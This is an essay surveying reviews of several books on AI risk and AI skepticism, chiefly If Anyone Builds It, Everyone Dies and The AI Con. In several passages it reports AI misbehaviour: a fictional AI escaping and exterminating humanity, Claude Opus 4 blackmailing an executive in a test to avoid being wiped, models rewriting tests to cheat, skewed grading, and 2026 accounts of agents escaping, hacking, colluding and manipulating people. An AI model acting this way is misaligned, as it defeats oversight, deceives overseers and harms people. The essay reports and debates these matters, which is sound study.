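Each chapter opens with a parable or anecdote, and the middle of the book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that runs on 200,000 chips, escapes from the company that built it and wipes out humanity. In one parable, gods who have each created a species compete for dominion, and an obscure ape god says he has already won because his creatures can think. A six-page story about alien birds that keep stones in their nests explains how an intelligent being could have values that make no sense to humans. Ball thought the parables had "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety", and noticed that in story after story, skeptics laugh at a wiser and more worried character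 shortly before dying horribly.

Watkins, though hostile to the book, thought the Sable story was its best part. Ethics Unwrapped found the stories entertaining and plausible on their face but hard to assess. It pointed out that ordinary evidence is difficult to produce because superintelligence may never exist, may be months or decades away, and may work in ways nobody can now imagine. Its reviewers weren't AI experts, so they judged only the chapter on why people ignore disasters, which uses Chernobyl and the Titanic as examples. They agreed with the chapter and added another explanation, the sunk-cost effect, by which companies that have already spent billions on AI will want to keep going even if it would be wiser to stop.

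McLauchlan gives the authors' answer to the complaint that their story sounds like science fiction, which is that a description of today's world would have sounded like science fiction to people 200 years ago. The authors expect a superintelligence to do the equivalent of centuries of human thinking in weeks, so an accurate account of what it might do should sound even stranger. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the argument just because it sounds strange, but it doesn't show that their story is likely, since most strange predictions are wrong.

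Ball's complaint has some force here, because a parable can make an idea clear but can't show that real AI systems behave that way. Wood tried to supply that evidence with real cases. In 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI trapped in a box, and by typing messages for two hours he persuaded at least two people to let him out, even though he had nothing to offer them. A chatbot called Big Sis Billie persuaded an elderly man from New Jersey to set off to meet it in New York, and he died after falling on the way. In a test with planted emails, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being wiped. The first two cases show that people are easy to manipulate. Only the third has much to do with an AI's goals, and researchers had designed that scenario to elicit such behavior.

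### Distraction from present harms

Aron ended his review by recommending that people work on "problems of science fact" such as climate change instead. This advice depends on his earlier objection that the argument is fatally flawed, in which case time spent on it would be wasted. But if there is even a modest chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, climate change is no reason to ignore them, and governments already deal with several dangers at once.

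Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a stronger version of the objection in an email to Wood. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at "2 percent or higher", but he thinks this has to be weighed against other threats that AI might help with, such as nuclear war and climate change, and against the hundreds of millions of people who will die of diseases that AI might help cure. Wood replied that even the slimmest chance of total destruction justifies caution. But a nuclear war or a pandemic also has a slim chance of killing everyone, and AI might make either one less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem because they think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, and a risk that high outweighs almost any benefit.

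Another version of this criticism is that the book helps the companies it attacks. *Who serves whom?*, ICWA's 2026 review of Doctorow's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide*, calls *If Anyone Builds It* a prime example of doom that flatters AI products by making them sound powerful enough to end the world. Frightening claims may well impress investors, but Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down those investors' projects, so their book is at best unreliable promotion.

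None of these critics spent much time on present harms themselves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Wood interviewed, came closest, since he thinks the real trouble with AI is the machine-written junk filling up software and people's lives. He also told Wood that AI has no goals of its own, that robots can do "pathetically little", and that anyone running from a killer robot should just shut the door. Shutting the door wouldn't help in the book's scenario, in which people whom Sable pays or manipulates do its early physical work.

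### The remedy

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason, they would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight and make AI research a crime. Countries that joined the treaty would destroy rogue data centers by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes", even at the risk of nuclear war. Reason's reviewer called this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and was unimpressed by Yudkowsky and Soares's assurance that the treaty would make little difference to most people's daily lives.

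Ball objected that the plan could kill as many people as the AI. He doubted that China would stand by while the United States bombed North Korea over its AI research. Levy also thought the book's proposals less likely than "the idea that software will murder us all".

Soares told Wood in an interview that countries should use force only as a last resort, if diplomacy fails, but should then be prepared to bomb data centers even in a rogue state with nuclear weapons: "You have to, because otherwise you die". Ball leaves out the diplomacy, but including it wouldn't remove his objection, because a treaty backed by a military threat is only as safe as the threat. Soares's reasoning also depends on his estimate of the danger. A serious risk of nuclear war could be worth taking to prevent superintelligence if it is almost certain to kill everyone, but if Aaronson's 2% is closer to the truth, the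 same airstrike could easily do more harm than good.

Critics disagreed about whether the remedy was too specific or too vague. Ball criticized the book for making "huge, confident recommendations" in areas outside its authors' expertise, while Byron wanted clearer instructions. MIRI posted an annotated draft treaty on the book's website when the book came out, so Byron's complaint applies more to the printed book than to the campaign.

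McLauchlan thought a halt unlikely because too many of the world's most valuable companies have bet on AI. The treaty would restrict chips made by Nvidia, then the most valuable company. Ethics Unwrapped was also less hopeful than the authors that anyone could delay superintelligence everywhere until it was safe. These are good reasons to expect the plan to fail, but they don't bear on whether the danger is real. Reviewers who dismissed the warning because the plan was unworkable also made an unsupported leap.

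The book is less despairing than some reviews suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares end by quoting C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was going to destroy everyone, people should be "doing sensible and human things" when it came.

### Barrat and Lovely

Ball, Watkins, Wood and McLauchlan don't mention James Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion*, despite its similar date and message. Ethics Unwrapped recommends Barrat's 2013 book in its reading list, but not the new one. Kirkus Reviews described the new book as a warning of "an urgent threat" and stressed the rivalry between companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Canfield's piece in the San Francisco Chronicle covered two new books that "foretell doom". One was probably Barrat's, but the headline quoted the other.

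Critics were evidently responding to Yudkowsky's long and peculiar history as well as to the idea that AI could destroy humanity.

Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* reached reviewers a year later. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, treated it as political economy. This avoided much of the argument over Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because a critic can accept that companies want to replace human labor without having an opinion on what a superintelligence would want.

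### After the agents broke out

In September 2026, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote an account of the year since. AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, then got onto the internet and started hacking other companies in July. Large groups of them worked together to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an AI manipulated people outside the company. In 2025, Wood and Levy could cite little more than laboratory tests of blackmail.

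Newspapers seldom review the same book twice, so the reappraisals come from smaller publications. *Book review* (Williams, 2026), written for Williams's environmental site The Earthbound Report, is the clearest example. Williams had refused to read the book because of its title, but changed his mind because he kept seeing it mentioned and people he respected thought it worth reading. He remarks in passing, as if it were now undisputed, that AI models have "proven themselves capable of deception, cheating, and escaping". He also found the book's explanation of how developers grow AI systems useful.

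But Williams is still frustrated by the authors' certainty. He asks why a superintelligence should want to consume everything, a drive he associates with American capitalism. The book argues that it wouldn't need a taste for consumption, because more energy and material would help with almost any goal. Williams reports a version of this answer but doesn't say why it fails. He argues more convincingly that it's hard to have a reasonable public debate about slowing AI down when one side keeps bringing up the death of everyone.

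The newsletter Changing Lanes' *Book Review* mainly criticized the book for never establishing that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer reposted the review in 2026, he added that a new report from Anthropic suggested "this might be starting to happen". Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. When it told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When a positive grade would lead to punishment, they gave positive grades 3% of the time.

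Something other than the quality of the transcripts evidently affected the models' grades, which supports the premise that the reviewer had doubted. It gives much weaker support to the rest of the book's argument, because the models seemed to want to spare someone from punishment, which is very different from wanting the Earth's resources for themselves.

Other writers did not change their views. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a Quillette essay on AI doom in general, still distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. That distinction was harder to draw in 2025, when several critics treated any worry about AI escaping human control as science fiction. By late 2026 a critic could take escaping AI systems seriously and still think Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong about the consequences.

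## Newspaper and magazine reviews of the skeptical books

Newspaper and magazine critics were kinder to the skeptical books than to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which five of its twelve outside reviewers disliked. Some complained that *The AI Con* was one-sided or ignored what AI does well, but they usually found a lot to praise too. Few critics checked the books' claims about how AI works. The one who checked most carefully, a physicist, agreed with what *The AI Con* says about the industry but thought it was wrong about the technology.

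### *AI Snake Oil* as a practical guide

In Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*, Elizabeth Quill, a former executive editor of the magazine, wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor "squarely achieve their stated goal" of helping people tell working AI from snake oil. She recommended the book to policymakers, people who use AI at work and anyone who searches online. Her review opens with an example from her own work. While writing about oceans in the solar system, she asked Google for ones that aren't water, and its AI summary suggested Enceladus, a moon of Saturn famous for its salt water.

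Her opening suits a general reader, but it illustrates the book's lesser complaint. The search summary comes from generative AI, software that produces text or images. Narayanan and Kapoor direct most of their criticism at predictive AI, because human behavior is so hard to predict. Most people have seen a chatbot make a mistake, but hardly anyone has watched a program score defendants for bail, so reviewers mostly had to rely on the book's own examples of predictive AI.

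Vij, in *Navigating the AI Hype*, a review for a Stanford student journal, picked one of the best examples from Narayanan and Kapoor's book. A model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk than others, which suggested they could go home early. These patients had done well because hospitals gave them more intensive care, so following the model's advice could have killed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's moral is that "a good prediction is not a good decision". Vij raised no objections and called the book balanced.

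Most other reviewers also presented it as a sensible guide. *Good AI, bad AI*, in the Indian science magazine Shaastra, described the book as a useful primer with a "clickbait title". *Beyond the buzzwords*, in Pakistan's The News, placed it between the pro-AI and anti-AI camps. Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker, in a passage quoted by the Privacy and Security Academy, wrote that the authors approach the replacement of workers "on a practical level". *The Fine Print on AI*, an academic policy review by Madhavan (2025), described the book as debunking myths, including reports that AI is sentient.

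The Book Review's *AI is Everywhere* went furthest, calling the book "ideologically-agnostic" and praising its authors for staying out of the debate over existential risk. But they take a side, spending a chapter arguing that civilization's real weak points are familiar ones, such as climate change and fragile democracies. The reviewer evidently mistook doubt about extinction for neutrality, though Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the chapter's argument.

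The main objection to *AI Snake Oil* was that it left out how relying too much on generative AI can discourage critical thinking. Quill raised this point, and Boulter (2026) made it his chief criticism in *Review of AI Snake Oil*, written for an academic ethics journal, where he worried most about the young. Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have replied, but they gave a partial answer in an interview with Princeton's engineering school. Kapoor hoped that AI would become part of many people's daily work. Narayanan compared useful AI to spellcheck, which people stop noticing once it works, though this comparison is less reassuring when a student has a chatbot write a whole essay.

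### *The AI Con* as a debunking and a polemic

Critics both enjoyed and disputed *The AI Con* more. Steven Poole reviewed it for The Guardian on 19 May 2025, under a headline about "debunking myths of the AI revolution". In the lines Bender and Hanna quote on the book's website, he found them "refreshingly sarcastic about what they think is just another tech bubble" and persuasive about the harm of relying on AI. The phrase "what they think" doesn't make clear whether Poole agreed that AI is a bubble.

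New Scientist's review came out the same day. According to *Media*, Bender's list of press coverage, its headline called the book "a one-sided attempt to puncture the AI bubble". Reviewer Alex Wilkins nonetheless found many of the arguments about social harm "compelling – and correct", whether or not AI is more powerful than Bender and Hanna suggest. They reproduce that qualification on their website, but Penguin's New Zealand page reduces the review to one word, "Compelling", so a shopper there would think New Scientist had endorsed the whole book.

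James Gleick, who writes books about science, reviewed the book for the New York Review of Books in *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters* (2025). He called it a "how-to manual" and accepted nearly all of it. Walters (2025), in *The ouroboros of hype*, a review for the design magazine Eye, compared it to a pail of ice-cold water and recommended it to casual readers. Sinclair, in *Nothing remotely intelligent here*, a review for the British socialist newspaper Morning Star, praised it as a "lucid critique".

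Three academics discussed the book's argument in more detail. Wilson (2025) runs an AI laboratory but reviewed the book favorably in *What are we talking about when we talk about AI?*, for the Australian magazine Inside Story. Luke Munn, a research fellow at the University of Queensland, liked the book but doubted its strategy in a review for The Conversation that Scroll.in reposted. The physicist Suvrat Raju was the most critical. In *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (2025), for The India Forum, Raju called the book valuable but "marred by a puzzling reluctance" to admit real advances.

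Bender and Hanna intended the sarcasm. They describe their method as academic analysis plus "pointed humor", and the forms of resistance they recommend include "ridicule as praxis", which was Wilson's favorite. According to Munn, they want people to treat companies that use generative AI as cheap or tacky. Mockery can make a product embarrassing, but it won't persuade a reader who finds it useful.

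Wilson also defended them against the charge of dismissing everything, pointing out that they acknowledge early on that well-made, helpful AI systems exist. Wilkins and Raju could accept that and still complain about how little space those systems get.

### *More Everything Forever*

The New York Times called Adam Becker's book "smart and wonderfully readable", according to the book's publisher, Hachette Book Group. The Times critic found "a resolute call for compassion" among the attacks on technology billionaires, and liked Becker's advice to pay more attention to this planet than to distant galaxies. Science News used Becker's conclusion as its headline, *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed*. New Scientist called the book "disturbing and important", which Becker's British publisher quotes in its advertising.

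*New Scientist* reviewed books on all sides of the argument. It called the case in *If Anyone Builds It* fatally flawed and *The AI Con* one-sided, but praised Becker's book. The verdicts may differ just because the reviewers were different, though Becker's book also contained less for them to dispute about what current AI can do.

Critics wrote about other things. One, excerpted on the review aggregator Book Marks, thought Becker was sharpest on longtermism but called his prose "snappy if at times predictable". The Space Review, many of whose readers would like to settle other planets, quoted Becker's line that Mars "would make Antarctica look like Tahiti", and its reviewer thought this might be an understatement. The endorsement is useful because a space publication has good reason to object if Becker gets Mars wrong, but it doesn't help in judging his doubts about superintelligence.

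### Criticism of companies

Reviewers treated Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* as reporting. Bishop's *AI will kill us/save us*, in Australian Book Review, covered it with *The AI Con* and opened with a description of an agitated Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Walters praised Hao's "eye-opening reportage" and called the book a companion to *The AI Con*, while Michael Noetel reviewed *Empire of AI* with *If Anyone Builds It*. Wilkins, Munn and Raju accepted most of what *The AI Con* says about the companies but were less persuaded by its doubts about AI's abilities.

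### The verdicts

In the table, a dash means no known objection or an unknown reviewer. For the reviews in The Guardian, New Scientist and the New York Times, this section uses quotes chosen by authors or publishers, plus headlines for the first two, so those reviews may seem slightly more favorable than they were.

| Book | Critic | Outlet | Verdict | Presents the book as | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
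| *AI Snake Oil* | Quill | Science News | Favorable | A practical guide | Leaves out the effect on critical thinking |
| *AI Snake Oil* | Vij | Stanford student journal | Favorable | A balanced guide | — |
| *AI Snake Oil* | — | Shaastra | Favorable | A primer | The title |
| *AI Snake Oil* | Boulter | Academic ethics journal | Favorable | A middle way between hype and panic | Neglects the effect on thinking |
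| *The AI Con* | Poole | The Guardian | Favorable | A debunking | — |
| *The AI Con* | Wilkins | New Scientist | Mixed | A polemic | One-sided |
| *The AI Con* | Gleick | New York Review of Books | Favorable | A how-to manual | — |
| *The AI Con* | Wilson | Inside Story | Favorable | A debunking | — |
| *The AI Con* | Munn | The Conversation | Favorable | A debunking | Attacking AI's intelligence misses the point |
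| *The AI Con* | Raju | The India Forum | Mixed | A provocative challenge to the industry | Ignores scientific advances |
| *The AI Con* | Walters | Eye | Favorable | An antidote to hype | — |
| *More Everything Forever* | — | New York Times | Favorable | A critique of billionaires and a call for compassion | — |
| *More Everything Forever* | — | New Scientist | Favorable | A disturbing warning | — |

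### Do language models understand anything?

The most disputed claim in *The AI Con* is that chatbots have no grasp of meaning. In 2021 Bender and her coauthors called a language model a "stochastic parrot". They meant that it joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". On this view, a model has learned which words tend to appear near "cat" but doesn't connect the word to an animal, as a person does.

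Gleick agreed, writing that large language models "do not think, and they do not understand" and can't make mental models of the world. He gave examples of their mistakes. When someone asked Google whether an actor was in the film *Heat*, its AI replied that Angelina Jolie was not in heat, and explained fertility in female mammals. The Chicago Sun-Times printed a chatbot's summer reading list on which ten of the fifteen books didn't exist. These cases show that the systems are unreliable, but not that they understand nothing, since people also make mistakes about subjects they understand.

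Raju tested the claim with chess. Players can record a game as a list of starting and ending squares, so that "d2d4" means a piece moved from d2 to d4. A model trained only to predict the next move in such lists would have no word for "pawn" or "queen". After a few moves there are far more possible positions than games in the training data, so the model couldn't rely on having seen the position before. If it kept making legal moves, Raju argues, it must have learned something about chess.

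Researchers have tried this, first on a small scale with chess and then in more detail with the board game Othello. They looked inside the Othello model and found that it had built its own representation of the game from written moves alone. That contradicts Gleick's statement about mental models, at least for a very small world.

Raju makes a similar argument about language. Modern models have a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That allows more than 10<sup>30</sup> sequences of six tokens, far more than all the sentences people have ever written. A model that answers long questions sensibly therefore can't just be repeating memorized text.

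This is correct but weakens Bender's case less than it seems to, because she claims that models recombine text without understanding it, and a recombined sentence can be new. The Othello experiment is better evidence against her. Bender could still reply that a list of moves contains everything there is to know about a game of Othello, whereas no amount of text contains everything there is to know about a cat. Raju partly concedes this when he says that models are poor at the physics of everyday life. The disagreement is then about how much of the world a system can work out from text.

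Wilson was well placed to check the claim, since his laboratory builds AI for law enforcement, but he mostly repeated it with enjoyment, comparing ChatGPT to a "lexical sausage factory". He also wrote that progress in the field was undeniably remarkable, and didn't try to reconcile this with the claim.

Other reviewers took more on trust. Aaron Hughey, a professor of counseling, reviewed the book for a Kentucky newspaper in *‘The AI Con’ should be required reading on AI fears* (2025). He was impressed by its 58 pages of notes, though he doesn't mention checking any of them, and he responded to passages from the book with "Exactly" and "Absolutely". He admitted that he had always been skeptical and that his approval might be confirmation bias, but he decided it wasn't.

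Munn thought the argument about intelligence was "a losing move". He argued that a simulation of thinking is enough in many jobs, because users readily imagine a mind behind it and managers want it to work. His example was Duolingo, whose engineering chief told staff to try an AI tool first for every task, however small. Munn preferred the simpler questions that Bender and Hanna ask elsewhere in the book, which a reader can ask without knowing how a neural network works: who benefits from a system, who suffers, and what those people can do about it.

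### Usefulness and jobs

Raju's strongest example of what the book leaves out is protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Scientists struggled with it for years until researchers made major advances with an AI model, work that won part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Raju says Bender and Hanna's discussion of AI in science covers researchers who misuse it but never mentions the prize.

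Bender and Hanna could answer with their argument that "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, so a program that predicts protein shapes lends no credibility to a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly compare the term "AI" to using "vehicle" for both bicycles and spacecraft. But Raju notes that the protein researchers drew on algorithms first developed for processing language, so these two technologies are related. And if the term covers unrelated things, a book that calls AI a con should identify which of them work.

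Narayanan and Kapoor say that some AI is useful, which is probably why few critics called them one-sided. Vij mentions their praise for Be My Eyes, an app whose AI assistant describes images for visually impaired people. Raju's position is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He agrees that software for predicting crime or child neglect deserves the name "AI con", but he thinks language models are a real scientific advance, even though their owners are greedy.

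Critics also disagreed about how AI will affect jobs. Bender and Hanna write that AI won't replace your job but will make it "a lot shittier", as people spend their time supervising machines. Wilson repeated this approvingly. Raju thought the book underestimated the danger to programmers. He compared Bengaluru, the center of India's software industry, to Mumbai and Ahmedabad about forty years ago, when the textile mills closed and a fairly privileged group of workers suddenly became poor. He also complained that the book overlooks how control of the technology by a small part of the United States affects the rest of the world.

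In *"The AI Con" Con*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who defends longtermism and so isn't a neutral critic, accused *The AI Con* of inconsistency. If AI produces useless slop, he asked, how can it be replacing writers? Bender and Hanna can answer this fairly easily, since bad software may still be cheaper than a good writer. Munn similarly writes that "AI doesn't need to work for it to work". This explains some job losses, but not those in fields where the software does the job well, which Raju thinks may include programming.

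### How critics treated the authors

Reviewers mostly mentioned the skeptics' backgrounds as a reason to trust them. Wilson called Bender and Hanna "highly qualified", and Shaastra described Narayanan and Kapoor as "domain experts". Quill spent one of its nine paragraphs on Narayanan and Kapoor, explaining that their book grew out of a 2019 talk by Narayanan whose slides went viral. Air Mail, an online magazine, introduced them simply as a Princeton professor and a graduate student who hope "the public can get a few things straight". Watkins wrote about Yudkowsky's childhood and fear of death, but none of these critics wrote about such things in the skeptics' lives.

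Gleick told one story about Bender's past. Google ordered two of her coauthors on the "stochastic parrots" paper, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, to take their names off it. They refused, and then resigned or lost their jobs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the paper by tweeting that he was a stochastic parrot too, "and so r u". The story adds to the book's authority by making Bender look like someone the industry fears.

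Interviewers paid more attention to Bender herself. In June 2025 the Financial Times published George Hammond's interview with her, using her remark "The emperor has no clothes" in the headline. Bender lists thirteen profiles and interviews between May 2025 and June 2026, nearly half of them in Italian, Spanish, Portuguese or German. KQED, a public radio station in San Francisco, presented her and Hanna as "AI hype busters". The newsletter AI Humanist began a profile by saying that she "knows she rubs some people the wrong way", and called her one of the world's foremost critics of AI. Journalists usually let the subject of such a piece explain her views at length and seldom bring in an opponent, so this coverage publicized the argument more than it tested it.

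Hanna got less attention than Bender, just as Soares got less than Yudkowsky, although a list that Bender keeps will naturally favor her. The same list includes five outlets that printed extracts from *The AI Con*, among them the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Literary Hub, so many people read parts of the book itself rather than a reviewer's account of it.

### Newer models and the reviews of 2026

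Critics noticed early that these books would become outdated. Quill warned that some details in *AI Snake Oil* might be out of date before people read it. Walters pointed out that *The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, too early to cover the Chinese company DeepSeek's success the following year.

Altman had said that he didn't expect to be smarter than GPT-5. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, the San Francisco Examiner called it a "disappointing debut". The same month, The New Yorker asked "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and a Los Angeles Times columnist told readers to say farewell to the AI bubble. All three articles are on Bender's press list. By October, Walters thought the book's timing was good because of "the emerging wave of AI scepticism".

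The objection became harder to dismiss as AI improved. Bentham's Bulldog wrote that the book describes the AI of 2020, and pointed to models that write large amounts of code and produce new mathematical proofs. Bender has answered that newer models are the same kind of thing. The headline of El País's February 2026 interview was her and Hanna's statement that people imagine a mind behind AI text when "there are only numbers". If text alone can never produce understanding, no test result will change that. But a proof can be correct even if its author didn't understand it, so this answer doesn't defend the book's claims about usefulness.

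*AI Snake Oil* is less likely to become outdated as generative AI advances, because its main claim is about prediction software, which Kapoor told Princeton's interviewer relies on "decades-old tools". He said in the same interview that generative AI had been improving at a very impressive rate.

Paperback releases gave critics little reason to revisit the books in 2026. The *AI Snake Oil* paperback had come out in 2025, and Page-A-Day's shop lists Becker's for 26 January 2027. But some writers came to the books late and judged them much as the first reviewers had. In March, *Forget the AI boosters and doomers, and focus on the “current harms”* (Wink, 2026) presented *The AI Con* as an alternative to both camps. In July, Boulter found *AI Snake Oil* "largely balanced" despite its title and recommended it as a guide to the current state of AI. He repeated its view that most announcements of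 revolutionary products are likely to be hype, but did not ask whether the previous two years supported that view.

The science writer John Horgan was the most enthusiastic reviewer. In *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, Horgan (2026) reported on a talk that Bender gave in April at the Stevens Institute of Technology, where he works. The school was about to introduce a degree in AI. In March he had been "mightily impressed" by a ride in a driverless Waymo taxi, but he then learned that people supervise the cars remotely and took this as support for the book. This supports the book only partly, because a car that occasionally needs human help may still do nearly all the driving. Horgan also suggested calling data centers "Job-Annihilating Black Holes", which doesn't fit well with the book's claim that AI won't take your job.

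Journalists still went to Bender for a skeptical view. National Geographic quoted her at the end of 2025 under a headline warning that AI could end humanity and that "We may soon learn if it's possible". Her university's Tech Policy Lab titled its summary of the article *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), which means nearly the opposite. In June, Ars Technica's *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026) called Cory Doctorow's new book "provocative", and Doctorow said in the article that he wrote it because he was sick of talking about AI.

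Wink, Horgan and Boulter all finished their reviews by mid-June 2026, before the AI agents' break-ins that July. Unlike Williams, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It* after the break-ins, they didn't have to consider escaping AI, so their steady approval doesn't show how a critic reading those books that autumn would judge them.

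## Reviews by people who belong to the debate, and reviews of both groups together

Writers with rival books or close ties to the AI safety movement also reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and even those who fear the dangers it describes mostly disputed its certainty. These reviewers know the arguments, so they tend to object more precisely than newspaper critics do. They also have a stake in the book's success, such as sales of their own books or the standing of a cause, and don't always disclose it.

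### Becker and Marcus

Adam Becker's review, "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", appeared in The Atlantic three days after the book came out. He called the book "tendentious and rambling" and said it made no evidence-based scientific case. He accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares are sincere but wrote that they are "just wrong". Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes his argument that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem.

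Becker had published *More Everything Forever* five months earlier. That book begins with Yudkowsky's ideas, including his hopes for perfect health and immortality, according to *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025). Becker could hardly have praised Yudkowsky's new book without undermining his own. If a line at the foot of the review named Becker's latest book, readers would learn that he writes about the subject, but not that he had already written against Yudkowsky.

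David Karpf was more open about his connections. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, he recorded a conversation with Becker about everything that annoyed them in the book. He told his newsletter's readers that Becker is a friend, linked to his own review of Becker's book, and urged them to buy it. He disclosed the friendship clearly, but two friends who agree are unlikely to test each other's objections.

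Gary Marcus, whose *Taming Silicon Valley* mixes skepticism with alarm, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the Times Literary Supplement. Max Tegmark had called it the most important book of the decade, and the New York Times had likened it to Scientology. Marcus wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* that the truth was "somewhere in between". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly recommends the book, quotes Marcus's review at length and answers it in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

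Marcus begins with eight points of agreement, including that AI might go rogue, that nobody knows how to make AI reliably behave in ways compatible with human interests, and that superintelligence might come relatively soon. He then reduces the book's argument to three premises: superintelligence is coming, it will try to eliminate everyone, and people can stop it only by not building it. He mostly accepts the first and disputes the other two.

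Marcus responds to the second premise by pointing out that existing AIs have shown no malice. Mowshowitz answers this objection by noting that the book doesn't expect any, since people also destroy things they are indifferent to when those things are in the way. Marcus's objection to the third premise is that an AI's first attack might fail, after which people would fight back. Mowshowitz thinks even a large chance of losing that fight is reason enough not to build the AI. This is a good argument for a halt, but a weaker claim than the one in the book's title.

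Marcus also says there is a statistical mistake in the book's argument. In its story the AI makes biological weapons, blackmails people and escapes detection, and each step that has to succeed makes the whole story less likely. Five steps with a 50% chance each would all succeed only about 3% of the time. Mowshowitz answers that the AI in the book tries many routes and has backups. With ten independent routes, each with that 3% chance, at least one would succeed about 27% of the time, so Marcus is wrong to treat the story as a single chain. But the routes wouldn't really be independent, because a failed attack would put people on guard. The argument about backups also doesn't establish that the AI is almost certain to win.

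Marcus ends his review by wishing the book had said more about alternatives to language models, which is a cause of his own. He has long argued that language models are the wrong way to build reliable AI.

### Reviewers who share the authors' fears

Clara Collier edits Asterisk, a magazine close to the effective altruism movement. In *More Was Possible* she says that she worries about superintelligence and is a rationalist, like Yudkowsky and Soares. She still advises newcomers to skip their book and read Yudkowsky's old blog posts, because "at least you'll be getting the real argument".

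Her main complaint is that the book never defends fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go very quickly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky's older case relied on this idea, but Collier says the book gives it only two sentences, in the introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares still insist that humanity will get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Collier thinks this follows only if earlier systems are too different to learn from. If AI improves gradually, researchers can make their mistakes on weaker systems and correct them. Philip Ball had complained in The Spectator that the book doesn't explain how today's AI would lead to superintelligence, but Collier could identify fast takeoff as the explanation Yudkowsky used to give.

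She also objects to how the book uses evidence. The book argues that AIs will have alien goals because developers grow them through training instead of designing them. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AIs by hand. That is a fair reason to doubt that the evidence changed his mind, although his conclusion could still be right for the newer reason.

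Max Harms replied in a LessWrong post, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He argued that people may learn something from a weak AI's failed takeover attempt, but would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier admitted in the comments that her review had used the most extreme version of the takeoff idea, which was "not accurate", but she still thought the book's argument needs a sudden jump.

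They tested this on Sable, the book's fictional AI, which thinks for sixteen hours one night and works out how to escape. One commenter said that Sable merely has more of an ability that earlier AIs had, and pointed to Claude models that rewrote tests to cheat at coding. Collier asked why studying those earlier models wouldn't then help contain Sable. The book's answer is that companies rely on shallow tricks that a deeper intelligence will eventually get around. Collier thinks calling the safeguards shallow assumes what the authors need to prove. She would have accepted a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

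Both sides can find some support in the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. The break-ins were the kind of mistake Collier hoped people could learn from, made by systems too weak to take over, but they happened despite the safeguards companies had at the time.

Some of the book's supporters were impatient with this kind of review. In a post Mowshowitz quotes, the writer Aella compared such reviewers to scientists who respond to a warning about an asteroid by complaining that it is 20% slower than claimed. Collier's review answers this well by arguing that the proposed limit of eight advanced chips makes sense only if the danger is a single AI that no other system can monitor or counter. Someone who expects gradual progress would choose different research and laws.

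Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was much kinder. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Alexander's review "very positive". According to Collier, Alexander recommended the book to general readers but was much less certain of its main premise than its authors were. He also disliked the Sable story. Alexander had helped write a competing scenario, the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, in which several AIs become more capable and power-seeking over years. By October 2026 he was openly taking part in the public argument. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), he called Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California bans duels.

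Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, also recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though it hadn't convinced him. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he called its first two parts the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience, but the last part, on what to do, "pretty bad". Shakeel Hashim, who reviewed the book for the AI newsletter Transformer, agreed with its warning but found it "such a chore to read". The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, criticized its comparisons with evolution and thought its proposals distracted from other proposals.

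Alexander and Shlegeris were partly judging whether the book would be good for the public to read, and a favorable review on those grounds is weak evidence that the reviewer accepts the argument. Collier rejected that standard, writing that she cares more about whether the arguments are solid than about raising awareness. Kelsey Piper similarly wrote in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that "the only question that matters" is whether the book is correct.

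The chief executive of the Center for Effective Altruism had the clearest conflict of interest, though he didn't write a full review. He criticized the book on Twitter for its certainty, and he serves on the Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, one of the companies whose work the book says governments should stop. Richard Korzekwa, who recommended the book on Facebook, told readers that he had helped with its launch.

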